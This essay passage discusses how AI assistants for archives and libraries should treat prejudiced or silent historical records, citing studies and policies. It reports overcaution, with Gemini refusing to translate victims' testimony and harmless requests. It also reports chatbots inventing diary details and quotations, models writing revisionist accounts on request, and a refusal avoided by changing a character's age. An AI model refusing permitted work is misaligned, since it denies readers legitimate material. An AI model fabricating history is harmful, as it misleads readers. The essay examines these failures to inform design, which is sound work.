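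One passage poses a dilemma because it describes sexual contact with a fifteen-year-old servant. Gemini refused to translate it even with the adjustable filters off, but translated it once Tekgürler changed the age to twenty. Developers have very good reasons to stop a model from producing sexual material about children, and a library might reasonably withhold the passage from a public assistant. But Gemini also refused to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl reports that she was sexually assaulted. A rule that crude would also remove victims' testimony.

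If a library withholds something, its assistant should mark the omission and explain how a researcher can consult the original. Tekgürler warns that software often moves on to the next sentence after an error, so a refusal can go unnoticed in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and newer models may block far less, but a library can check for missing text by counting the sentences that go in and come out.

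### Gemini's soldiers of 1943

In February 2024, Google's image generator distorted history by adding people rather than leaving them out. Users who asked Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and it also showed America's founders as racially diverse. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within weeks of launching it. The company explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

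In August 2024 Google began to let Gemini generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users and using a newer model, Imagen 3. It has released other image models since, so the episode is a poor guide to what Gemini draws today. Showing a range of people makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, but in a picture of Hitler's army it hides the racism that a pupil may be trying to learn about. Text assistants can go wrong in a similar way. An assistant told always to use inclusive language might write that "residents" elected a colony's assembly when the law let only white landowners vote.

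### Is the model's memory good enough?

An assistant that corrects sources from its parametric knowledge needs that knowledge to be reliable, however it weighs memory against a retrieved passage. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested models on HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, a distortion that a government or movement has promoted. One event is the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. Soviet officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident.

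The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label. Five mid-sized models answered these 5,500 prompts, and three other models decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The researchers then repeated the test with prompts that asked for the revisionist version.

| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral prompts | Non-factual answers when asked for the false account |
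|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, the models endorsed the false account outright in only 0.8% to 4.2% of their non-factual answers. More often they softened or left out the worst facts, such as by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". GPT-4.1-mini did this in 54.5% of its non-factual answers, or roughly 6% of all its answers. Other non-factual answers presented the true and false accounts as equally valid.

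Museum labels and social media posts were among the least factual formats, while fact checks and structured records were among the most factual. When asked for a museum label about Kyshtym, one model described a dam bursting and sweeping away villages. If an assistant used this memory to correct a Soviet report that covered up the disaster, its correction would also be false.

The second column of figures measures the models' willingness to write falsehoods more than their knowledge. One type of prompt asked for a post defending a country against "false accusations", and a model could write one even if it would have answered a plain question correctly. That is still a problem for a library, because someone could ask its assistant for a leaflet saying that the Clayton workers had always received their wages, then circulate it as the library's account.

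These percentages are rough. No historians helped build the collection, and seven countries supply 84% of the events. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the judging models matched their majority verdict 86% of the time. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, which should have more knowledge and may resist more.

More capable models will still be more accurate on some subjects than others. The five models did fairly well on Germany and Russia, with non-factual rates of 11% and 12%, perhaps because scholars have documented Nazi and Stalinist crimes thoroughly. The rate for Guinea, which the researchers chose as a thinly documented case, was above 35%. A model may have no information about a strike on one sugar estate.

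A model with no knowledge of a source may invent something more agreeable than the truth. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, asked three chatbots about the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, which isn't available online. In the real entry, from 1944, she hopes to be no weaker than the Japanese women who died on Saipan. Gemini placed her on the island, which she never visited, and described her turning from pride to "profound disillusionment", which makes her much easier for a modern reader to like. ChatGPT made up quotations. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no verifiable sources. Sand gave the chatbots no documents and tried only one diary, so this can't show how often they invent things.

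An assistant can probably reject the medical officer's claim that labourers feel less pain from memory, because modern medicine contradicts it. But to change the number of strikers at Clayton or supply their motives, it needs a document that it can cite and the reader can check.

### Who decides what counts as a correction

Even a well-supported correction needs someone with the authority to make it. Students at Dartmouth College campaigned against the Library of Congress subject heading "Illegal aliens", and in 2016 the library announced that it would replace the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Republicans in Congress objected, and the library didn't replace it until 2021, when it used "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration".

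President Trump went much further in his executive order *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History* (27 March 2025). He wrote that a "revisionist movement" had spent a decade replacing facts with ideology and presenting the United States as inherently racist and oppressive. He told the vice president to seek to remove "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums. He also told the interior secretary, whose department includes the national parks, to remove content that "inappropriately disparage[s] Americans past or living".

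NPR's *Trump executive actions show how he wants to reshape U.S. history* (2025) quotes the Organization of American Historians calling Trump's executive order "a disturbing attack on core institutions" and a White House spokesman saying Trump was "restoring truth and common sense". The dispute predates the order, and MacGillis (2026), in *How the Smithsonian Became the Latest Front in Trump’s Culture War*, traces it through decades of criticism by conservatives and other groups.

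In January 2026 the National Park Service removed an exhibit in Philadelphia about nine people whom George Washington had enslaved in the house he used as president. A judge ordered most of it restored, but an appeals court overruled her on 18 June (Richards, 2026, *Appeals court clears Trump to remake slavery exhibit*). The court found that the city had suffered no concrete injury and that the Park Service owned the site. Richards writes that the planned new panels replaced much of the material about the nine people with general information about slavery and abolition. Judge Thomas Hardiman, who wrote the ruling, called the new panels "full of historical context" and said they acknowledged the evil of slavery.

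Angel Kelley, a judge in Massachusetts, took the opposite view of the wider campaign. On 12 June she ordered the government to restore what it had changed and accused it of rewriting history "with a white-out pen", according to *Judge orders Trump administration to restore National Park changes* (Golden and Kruesi, 2026). On 2 July another appeals court put her order on hold, according to *Trump wins court reprieve from restoring slavery, climate park exhibits* (Raymond, 2026).

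Later that month, Trump ordered temporary warning signs for the Smithsonian's American history museum. Hallas (2026), in *Trump orders warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian*, reports that the signs were to direct visitors to a White House report accusing the museum of putting ideology over historical fact. They had not gone up by 24 September, when MacGillis wrote about them. Such a sign is a flag, even if a hostile one, because visitors could still compare the exhibits with the report, which they can't do once a panel has been removed.

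Supporters of the order could fairly argue that curators also choose what to emphasise, that nobody elected them and that taxpayers pay for the museums. This gives an elected government some claim to decide which subjects a public museum covers, but it doesn't make the government's account of those subjects true. The Philadelphia ruling rested on the city's lack of standing and the ownership of the site, not on whose panels were more accurate.

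In Philadelphia, visitors could see where the panels had been, and someone put up signs in their place. If officials told an archival assistant to avoid disparaging the planters, its next answer about Clayton would be milder, and readers would not see that anything was missing. A library can publish these instructions, keep the earlier versions, and record who changed them, when and why, as archivists do with a revised catalogue entry.

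## Answering when the archive is silent

Suppose the great-granddaughter next asks whether any women joined the strike at Clayton. The planters' weekly doesn't mention women, the assistant finds nothing else, and it answers, "The records show no evidence that women took part." She will probably take that as a no. But a search of one library's scanned documents could return nothing on the subject for any of five reasons:

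| Reason | What it would mean at Clayton | What she could do next |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't happen | Only men stopped work | Nothing, since the answer really is no |
| Nobody recorded it | Women struck, but no one wrote it down | Ask relatives, or look for indirect evidence |
| Nobody kept the record | The estate burned its pay-books | Look for copies sent to the government |
| Nobody digitised it | The magistrate's file is on a shelf in another archive | Write to that archive |
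| The search missed it | A scanned report calls the women "female immigrants" | Search again in the words of the period |

Trouillot's four moments cover what people leave out, but chat users also have to allow for what the search software misses. The assistant would write the same sentence in all five cases, even though women took part in four of them.

A better answer would be, "The search found no mention of women in the strike. It covered the planters' weekly, which rarely described individual workers, but no court or estate records." The library could also let the assistant search catalogue entries for unscanned files and any lists of records that earlier staff destroyed. The assistant could then tell her that a magistrate's file exists and where to find it.

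### How much an empty search proves

An archive's silence is sometimes good evidence that an event did not happen. How good depends on how likely the event was to leave a record that the search would find.

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that an event happened. Let r be the chance that, if it did happen, it left a record that the search finds. The event happened without leaving such a record with probability p(1 − r), and it didn't happen with probability 1 − p. If there are no false records, an empty search means that one of these two things is true, so the probability that the event happened anyway is:

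p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A user might ask whether a colonial governor visited a certain port in May 1820, when the probability before searching was 0.5. Newspapers, dispatches and expense accounts recorded governors' movements, so r, the chance that a visit left a findable record, might be 0.9. Out of 1,000 such cases, the governor made the visit in 500 and left a findable record in 450 of those. The search finds nothing in the other 550 cases, 50 of which are visits, so the probability of a visit after an empty search is about 0.09. The assistant could reasonably reply that the governor probably didn't go.

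If the same question is about an enslaved woman, p is the same but r is 0.1. The search finds only 50 of the 500 visits. The other 450 are among the 950 empty searches, so the probability of a visit after an empty search is about 0.47, barely lower than the 0.5 before the search.

The value of r combines the last four reasons in the table. If the chance that someone recorded the woman's visit was 0.4, that someone kept the record 0.7, that a library scanned it 0.5 and that the search found it 0.7, r is their product, about 0.1. Scanning everything that survives and searching it perfectly would raise r only to 0.28, because the visit may never have been recorded or the record may not have been kept. After an empty search, the probability would still be 0.42.

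The kind of event matters as well as the person. History News Network points out that enslavers barred enslaved people from literacy on threat of torture, sale or death, so historians often have to rely on owners' and traders' records. A trader had good reason to record a woman's price, but little reason to record what she thought of him. The historian Marisa Fuentes, quoted by Full Stop, calls enslaved women's inner lives "impossible to retrieve" from the documents of a slave society. If r is 0, the formula returns p, so silence is not evidence either way.

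All these values are invented, and a library could rarely measure the real ones, so an assistant that told a reader "47%" would be claiming precision it doesn't have. But staff can tell the assistant which kinds of event the collection would normally record, and the assistant can tell the reader whether the event in question was one of them.

### Looking for Jacob

ChatLoS, a chatbot that answers questions from the Maryland State Archives' Legacy of Slavery collection, shows how easily a reader could misunderstand an empty result. Gnanasekaran and Marciano (2024) describe it in *Leveraging OpenAI's LLMs and Cloud-based Learning-as-a-Service (LaaS) Solutions*. They started with newspaper advertisements for the sale of enslaved people. The archive had more than 2,100 of these from 1824 to 1864, and the researchers used 764 from the first ten years.

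The researchers asked ChatLoS about a man called Jacob, as a descendant might. It found an advertisement that named him and summarised it correctly, which they confirmed against the scan. But a descendant looking for a Jacob sold in 1850 would find nothing, because the test collection stops in 1834. For that question r is 0, however good the search is. The collection may also miss people sold in the 1820s, since an owner could have sold someone without advertising.

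Under its prompt, the model had to admit when the retrieved text didn't contain an answer. Asked who George Washington was, ChatLoS replied that its context had no information about him. The researchers counted this as a pass, which was fair because they were testing whether it would keep to the advertisements. Nobody would conclude from that reply that Washington never existed, but a descendant who got it about Jacob might well conclude that no record of him survives.

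Gnanasekaran (2025), in *Enhancing Access to Cultural Archives*, explains that this version also couldn't count its advertisements, because the model received only a few of the 764 for any one question. A second version counted them correctly by running code over the whole table. With that version, an empty result for "Jacob" would mean that the table has no Jacob, at least under that spelling. The director of the Legacy of Slavery programme, who tried the chatbot, warned that family historians often don't know how a record spells a name.

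### Why models answer anyway

ChatLoS was practising abstention, which means declining to answer when the retrieved material doesn't support an answer. Anthony Mudet and Souhail Bakkali also instruct their system for historical newspapers to abstain, in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering* (December 2025). When information is missing, their prompt tells the system to reply, "I cannot answer this question based solely on the provided information." The system abstained on the question about Romans travelling between the stars, but they suspect it may be too cautious when the passages support part of an answer. At Clayton, it might refuse to answer the question about women without mentioning that it had found a report of the strike.

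Most gaps in an archive are harder to notice than a lack of material on Roman space travel. The user asks a sensible question, and the search returns something that looks close, because search tools normally return their best matches, however poor. Archibot drops any passage that scores below 40% of the top score, but that wouldn't help here because the top passage always passes.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what models do when the archive lacks the answer. The researchers used two sets of questions, 557 in total, and removed the passages containing each answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often three Claude models then abstained on each set.

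| Model | Ordinary search | Standing instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence | Search tool reports that it found nothing reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.4%, 2.0% | 21.4%, 20.0% | 2.7%, 4.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8%, 2.3% | 11.3%, 16.7% | 1.6%, 4.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.6%, 40.7% | 24.9%, 47.3% | 34.2%, 80.3% |

With ordinary search, Opus 5.5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory and about half incorrectly, though the scoring somewhat overstates the errors. The standing instruction helped Opus more than a message from the search tool did, while the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 responded better to the message. When the message also suggested answering "unknown", Haiku's abstention rates were 69.6% and 91.7%. A library would have to test both the instruction and the message with its own model.

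When the tested models used ordinary search, 65% of their wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. An assistant searching an archive could similarly give one Jacob another Jacob's age and owner.

The researchers could send the message at the right moment because they knew which answers they had removed. A library would instead need software to recognise a failed search. The strictest detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried was a language model that judged the passages. It caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Each of those refusals would turn a reader away from a record that the library holds.

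Opus knew many of these answers because the questions were about subjects on Wikipedia. It could hardly know who went on strike at Clayton, so it might abstain more often or guess. Staff could find out by asking their assistant about an estate that never existed, because *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on things that don't exist reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. A model trained to reason at length may not do better, since the same paper cites evidence that such training makes abstention worse.

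Retrieved passages also seem to make models less willing to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. Some of that drop is welcome, because the passages answered some of the questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) separated the benefit from the harm by testing nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised the average share of correct answers from 55.5% to 68.8% on answerable questions, but lowered the share of correct abstentions from 54.7% to 47.7% on unanswerable ones.

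Questions that take several steps to answer are harder still. For example, an assistant asked what became of the eldest daughter of the man who led the Clayton strike should decline to answer if nobody knows who led it. In *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten models declined for the right reason on only 42.9% of 889 such questions. The models did best on questions with a false premise, which a retrieved document can contradict. When the fact was unknown, they succeeded on 11% to 27% of questions, perhaps because few documents record that a fact is unknown.

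The nine-model study found that models abstained more often when the search returned evidence that the question had no answer. Archivists could write documents that provide this evidence. For example, if a finding aid says that no Clayton pay-books from before 1900 survive, and the library makes that note searchable, the assistant can cite the note instead of guessing.

A library might also have software check whether the passages are sufficient before the assistant answers. Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient if they contain what is needed for a plausible, definitive answer, even if that answer is false. By this definition, the planters' report is sufficient to explain the strike, because "agitators told them to" is a plausible answer. Adding the magistrate's file could make the passages insufficient, because the definition excludes contradictory information. An assistant that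 relied on this check alone might repeat the editor's account when it had no other, then decline to answer once it had better evidence.

### Historians who fill gaps openly

Abstention avoids false claims, but it also leaves out the same people the records left out. Some historians of slavery have found this unacceptable.

*Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) is about a girl called Venus who died aboard a slave ship. The trial of the ship's captain preserved her name and very little else. Hartman responds with "critical fabulation", in which she rearranges what the documents contain, retells it from other points of view and imagines what might have happened, while reminding readers that nobody can know. MoMA's *1980–Today* describes this as imagining "not only what was, but also what could be". Hartman considered giving Venus a friendship with another girl who died on the ship, but decided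 that she mainly wanted the scene to console herself.

Fuentes stays closer to inference. She studied Bridgetown, Barbados, where enslaved women made up most of the population in the eighteenth century. In AAIHS's *Enslaved Women, Violence, and the Archive*, she discusses a court case about a white woman's adultery and a possible attempted murder. The surviving papers don't mention Black women, but the white woman's lover had sent an enslaved boy across town to her house dressed as a Black woman. Fuentes argues in *Q&A, Marisa Fuentes, Dispossessed Lives* (2017) that the disguise shows how common it was to see Black women out in the town at night. She calls this reading "along the bias grain", after the diagonal along which woven cloth stretches.

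Readers can't check an imagined scene and may later remember it as fact. An imagined life may also reflect the writer's hopes more than the dead person's experience, as Hartman herself feared. Fuentes's inference is easier to test but could still be wrong, since one disguise is weak evidence of a town's habits, and she acknowledges stretching documents further than historians usually allow. The best reply to these objections is that keeping strictly to the documents isn't neutral either, because a history of Bridgetown that mentioned only those in the court papers would leave out most of the town's people.

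These methods don't justify a chatbot that invents things. Hartman read the trial, chose what to imagine and put her name to it, so a critic can dispute each choice. Her later book *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* opens with a "Note on Method", which she discusses in *Intimate History, Radical Narrative*, so readers know what kind of history it is. A model gives no such notice when it fills a gap in an ordinary answer, as Gemini did when it invented its account of the Japanese schoolgirl on Saipan. A model also tends to add whatever is typical of similar stories, while Hartman and Fuentes look for people the typical story leaves out.

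A library could make such passages honest by labeling them "imagined", but they would still have no research behind them. An assistant can more safely report an inference like Fuentes's, because it can credit her and show her reasoning so readers can judge it.

An assistant can also invent a life using only real documents. The third version of ChatLoS links the sale advertisements to two other sets of records, using details such as names, owners and counties. When asked to trace someone's path to freedom, it gave John Howard as an example. An owner advertised him for sale on 15 August 1829, a deed of manumission released him from slavery on 28 September 1830, and he received a certificate of freedom on 25 October. The programme's director said this was exactly the kind of story he wanted to tell.

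The answer may well be true, but it depends on all three documents referring to the same John Howard. Gnanasekaran acknowledges that some links may be missing or wrong, particularly because spellings of names vary. If the documents referred to two different men, the answer would describe a life nobody lived, even though every date in it came from a genuine source. The assistant should therefore tell readers which details the records share and whether any of those details is more distinctive than a name.

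### Gaps that should stay

The people a record describes, or their descendants, may not want an assistant to fill the gap. King's Digital Lab's *Prototyping a RAG System for Digital Humanities* describes a small assistant built for the iREAL project from records of Aboriginal schools in New South Wales between 1876 and 1979. The developers stayed in constant contact with the project's Indigenous Australian co-leads. They published the code but kept the records private and never opened the assistant to the public, because they had built it to start a discussion about using AI with such material.

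The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, support this kind of restraint. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A library that followed only FAIR might scan the school files and let anyone query them. Under CARE, Aboriginal communities would decide whether it could do so and on what terms.

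Officials may have written about children and parents who never agreed to it, in remarks scattered through files that few people would read in full. With an assistant, a stranger could type a surname and get a paragraph collecting what those officials wrote about one family. Names can also come up in answers to unrelated questions. King's Digital Lab therefore recommends that, where material may name or show Aboriginal people who have died, users see a warning before they reach either the records or the assistant.

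If a community has restricted some records, it would be a lie to say "no records exist." The assistant could say, "Some records on this subject are restricted. The archive can tell you who decides on access." Even that may sometimes reveal too much, for instance about a secret ceremony, so the community should agree to the wording. If the model learned about the ceremony from an anthropologist's book during training, removing the documents isn't enough. The assistant also needs an instruction not to fill the gap from memory.

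Restricting records like these could deny descendants the school files they may need to trace relatives or to prove how teachers treated children, and a government could cite cultural sensitivity to hide its own misconduct. The CARE principles partly address this by giving authority over the files to Indigenous peoples rather than to the institution that holds them. But members of a community can disagree, and the principles don't settle who speaks for them. An archivist working with the community can at least consider each request, and might give a granddaughter her grandmother's file even though a public assistant shouldn't summarise it for everyone.

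## Choosing between voicing, flagging and correcting

An archivist who knows why someone wants a record can tailor the answer. An archival AI assistant usually has only a typed question, so somebody has to decide in advance how it will treat a prejudiced source. The easiest way to compare voicing, flagging and correcting is to apply each to the same question.

### Why did the Santals rise in 1855?

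A student asks, "Why did the Santals rise against the Company in 1855?", meaning the East India Company, which then governed much of India for Britain. The archive holds mainly British officials' letters, and the search returns only the note that the railway employee W. C. Taylor wrote on 7 July 1855. The four answers below are invented examples.

A voiced answer might read, "The Santals rose because they believed that one of their gods had appeared in human form to rule the country. On his orders, four or five thousand of them armed themselves to kill all Europeans and influential Indians."

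The answer contains no insulting words, and it tells the student that religion mattered, which the rebels themselves might well have said. But it presents a frightened man's partly second-hand report as the library's own explanation, and the student has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

A flagged answer might be: "The search found one explanation, in a note by W. C. Taylor, a railway employee who feared being murdered and wanted troops. He had heard that a god had ordered the Santals to kill Europeans and influential Indians. The search found no statement by a Santal."

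The student now knows why Taylor might have exaggerated and whose account is missing, but she has learned more about why Taylor was afraid than about why the Santals rebelled, which was her question.

A corrected answer might be: "The Santals rose because moneylenders had trapped them in debt, and landlords and officials had mistreated them. They had asked the government for help before they took up arms."

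This answer would be the most useful for an essay, but the student can't tell that none of it comes from the note. It also leaves out the god, so if Andersen is right that the rebels had religious as well as social motives, the assistant has removed one of their own reasons along with Taylor's panic.

A combined answer might be: "Historians usually explain the rising by debts to moneylenders, abuses by landlords and officials, and failed petitions, though they disagree about how much religion mattered. In the letter found here, W. C. Taylor, a railway employee who wanted troops, wrote instead that a god had ordered the Santals to kill Europeans and influential Indians. The search found no account by a Santal, but officials sometimes filed rebels' statements with their letters."

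The student gets most of what she needs, at about twice the length of the voiced answer. The library must also have a modern history that the assistant can cite; otherwise the first sentence relies on the model's memory. If the answer began with Taylor, a student who stopped reading early would remember only his account of the god. But beginning with the historians makes him look simply mistaken, when he may have been partly right about religion.

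All four answers leave the phrase "against the Company" unchallenged, even though Taylor's note lists influential Indians among the targets and the Santals owed much of their debt to Indian moneylenders. An assistant can treat its sources very carefully and still accept a doubtful assumption in the user's question.

### The case for each default

The best argument for voicing as a default has more to do with convenience than with respect for the past:

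1. Most of what people look up in an archive is routine, and sources usually get routine facts right.
2. Naming the source of every routine fact makes answers tedious, and readers learn to skip the names.
3. Anyone who doubts an answer can open the documents cited beside it.
4. So the assistant should simply state what its sources say.

The claim about citations is the easiest to attack. Few readers open citations, and those who most need to don't suspect a problem. The argument still works for steamer timetables, where a mistake rarely matters.

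Flagging depends on what a library can know:

1. A library usually knows who made a document, but much less often whether that person was right.
2. It should state as its own view only what it has grounds to believe.
3. Readers who know who is speaking, and what that person wanted, can judge the claim for themselves.
4. So the assistant should report what the source says and name the source.

The weak point here is the confidence in readers. Once the student knows that Taylor wanted troops, she can discount his explanation, but she has no other explanation to replace it with. Libraries also get provenance wrong, but staff can correct a catalogue entry more easily than they can teach every reader the history of Bengal.

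The argument for correcting starts from what readers want:

1. Most people who ask about the past want to know what happened, not what an official thought.
2. Many will read the answer and never look at the document.
3. The model has learned from later research that the document's writer couldn't have known.
4. So the assistant should give the best present-day account.

A critic should question the model's knowledge. It is probably good enough for the Santal rising, which historians have studied for well over a century, but not for a strike on one sugar estate. Readers can't tell from a confident answer whether the model knows enough about the event.

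A rough calculation shows when each default makes sense. Let s be the probability that the source is wrong, m the probability that the model's correction is wrong, and h the harm to a reader who believes something false. The expected harm is s × h for voicing and m × h for correcting. Flagging does a fixed harm, c, because the reader has more to read and gets an unfinished answer. If flags prevent false beliefs, flagging does the least expected harm whenever s and m are both greater than c/h.

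With c set at 1 and the other values invented, three claims come out differently:

| Claim | s | m | h | Cost of voicing | Cost of correcting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steamer arrived on 3 May | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Voicing |
| The Clayton workers left because of agitators | 0.7 | 0.4 | 20 | 14 | 8 | Flagging |
| Labourers feel less pain than Europeans | 0.999 | 0.001 | 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 | Correcting |

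Even if a fifth of readers believed the Clayton editor despite the flag, the expected loss from flagging would be 1 + 0.2 × 14 = 3.8, which is still less than for the alternatives. No library could measure these values precisely, but neither the source nor the model is reliable on most contested claims in an archive. Flagging is therefore the best starting point, though assistants should voice routine facts and correct claims when the outside evidence against them is overwhelming.

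### Does the kind of claim settle it?

A more precise rule would match the response to the kind of claim. For the Santal letters, it might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Four or five thousand Santals had gathered | Attribute the figure, and correct it if a better record exists |
| Word | "Insurgents" | Use a more neutral word, and quote the original where it matters |
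| Judgement | The planned attacks were robbery and murder, not punishment of oppressors | Say whose judgement it is |
| Omission | The earlier petitions | Say what is missing, and supply it if another document allows |

The rule would stop an assistant from altering a word inside a quotation, or from treating "murder" as a plain description just because an official used it. But somebody still has to sort the claims, which is hard because, as Guha's analysis of colonial letters showed, officials closely mixed fact and judgement. Omissions are even harder to handle, because an assistant can't notice the missing petitions unless it knows about them from another source.

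The right way to treat a claim also depends on the question, as it did with the Clayton editor's opinion of the workers. "A god ordered the Santals to fight" is a doubtful explanation of why they rose, but it is direct evidence of what Europeans in the district feared. To choose between voicing, flagging and correcting a claim, the assistant therefore needs to know both what kind of claim it is and what the reader is trying to do.

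### Five people with different needs

A historian studying official language asks exactly how Taylor described the Santals. She needs his words in quotation marks, with his spelling and a link to the scan. Neither a paraphrase nor a silently corrected quotation would give her the evidence she needs. She would want to know if software had transcribed the note and nobody had checked it, but she doesn't need to hear that Taylor was prejudiced.

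A ten-year-old in a museum asks why the Santals fought. He may not realise that "a railway employee wrote" is a reason for doubt, so the assistant has to do more of the judging for him: "Many Santals owed money they could never pay back, and asking the government for help hadn't worked. Many also believed a god had told them to fight. British people wrote most of the letters here, and they were afraid." Leaving out the historians' disagreement seems reasonable, because it gives him an answer he can follow. If he is Santal himself, the voiced answer would have told him only that his people set out to kill.

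Suppose a woman tracing a Santal ancestor asks whether the trial records mention him. The assistant should give her the old British spelling, "Sonthal", so she can search for herself, and present any match as a possible one. If an entry calls him a plunderer, the assistant could write, "The court convicted a man of this name of plunder." It shouldn't call him a freedom fighter either, since a conviction doesn't show that he joined the rising, let alone why.

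Attribution can make things worse with the lawyer. In *Dred Scott*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment overturned that ruling in 1868. "According to the Supreme Court, Black Americans cannot be citizens" names the source correctly, but naming the Court makes the claim more credible to a lawyer. Few lawyers would be misled about such a famous case, but an obscure property ruling from the same years could mislead one. The assistant should describe such a ruling in the past tense, give its date, say that an enslaved person was involved, and tell the lawyer to check whether it is still good law.

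In the last example, a parent asks the AI assistant for a library's collection of digitised Victorian household manuals what to give a teething baby. Remedies of the time often contained calomel, a compound of mercury. The answer "A manual of the 1880s recommended calomel" is properly flagged but still dangerous. The assistant should first say that calomel is poisonous, then point the parent to current medical advice. It should do so even if no document in the collection mentions the danger, because withholding the warning for lack of a citation could harm the baby.

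An assistant often can't tell who is asking. A parent and a historian of medicine might both type, "What did Victorians give teething babies?" If the assistant adds a safety warning for both, the historian only has to read one extra sentence. No single answer would suit a historian and a ten-year-old, but a museum knows whether it has put the assistant on a children's touchscreen or in a reading room. In other cases, the assistant could ask, "Would you like the original wording or an explanation?"

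### What the AI companies' rules imply

A library that builds its assistant on a commercial model also inherits the model maker's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec and issued the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address, and prejudiced documents will produce many such situations.

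*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those constraints. A "developer" here is a customer who builds an application, which would include the library. One of the five values, care, involves following relevant professional norms, which for an archive would presumably include quoting exactly and documenting changes.

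In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found that they were similar in philosophy and practice and that the order of authority was fundamentally unchanged. The detailed rules OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier are therefore still a reasonable guide to its approach, though OpenAI has since changed some defaults.

Under those 2025 rules, a model by default gives context on moral questions without taking a side, but it should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. The combined Santal answer fits these rules well. "Was the Company right to crush the rising?" is harder, because OpenAI's examples don't settle whether it is a moral question on which people differ or a question about a violation of rights.

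The 2025 rules also cover hateful quotations. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply attributes the quotation to an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s and explains how it dehumanises people. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives the same quotation but adds only that it dates from the 1930s and that the slogan was common. So a date alone isn't enough context. That user asked for an explanation, though, so it isn't clear how much framing a historian should get when she asks only for the wording.

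A separate rule lets models translate or summarise sensitive text they would not normally produce, but it covers "only content that the user includes directly". If the historian pastes a hateful pamphlet into the chat, the model can translate it under this rule. If she asks the archive's assistant to fetch and translate the same pamphlet, the rule doesn't apply, and the model has to rely on the more general permission to discuss hateful material in context. OpenAI reasons that people who already have a text gain little from a translation. This applies almost as well to a document the library has put online.

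OpenAI tells models not to impose an objective viewpoint on a role-play, so a museum could have a model play Taylor as a frightened, one-sided man. But neither the museum nor a visitor can override OpenAI's ban on hateful content, and the exception for historical material requires an objective point of view, which a character doesn't have. A simulated colonist who followed these rules would probably be milder than many real ones. A museum that wants visitors to see the prejudice itself would have to quote it outside the performance.

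Anthropic sets out its intentions for its model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which states that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Claude would break that rule by stating in its own voice that labourers feel less pain, but not by reporting that the medical officer wrote this. The rule doesn't cover a character's lines, because these are what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

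The constitution lets operators, the businesses and institutions that build on Claude, give it a persona and change many of its defaults. An operator can't make Claude deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, even in character, or stop it from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. If a library tells Claude to "answer only from the documents", Claude should still warn a user whose life is at risk from poison. Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to "playact as a controversial figure" in a way that is hurtful and publicly embarrasses Anthropic, which a museum would have to consider before asking Claude to speak as a slave trader.

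Anthropic discourages unnecessary caveats and unrequested moralising, which suits the historian. But the constitution gives little help in deciding when a caveat about a source is necessary. Claude should use judgement about the documents it retrieves, trusting an established programming tool and doubting a low-quality website. Taylor's note fits neither example because it is a genuine document, carefully preserved by a respectable archive, but a poor guide to why the Santals rebelled. The constitution mentions the weighing of search results as a subject on which Anthropic might issue more specific guidelines.

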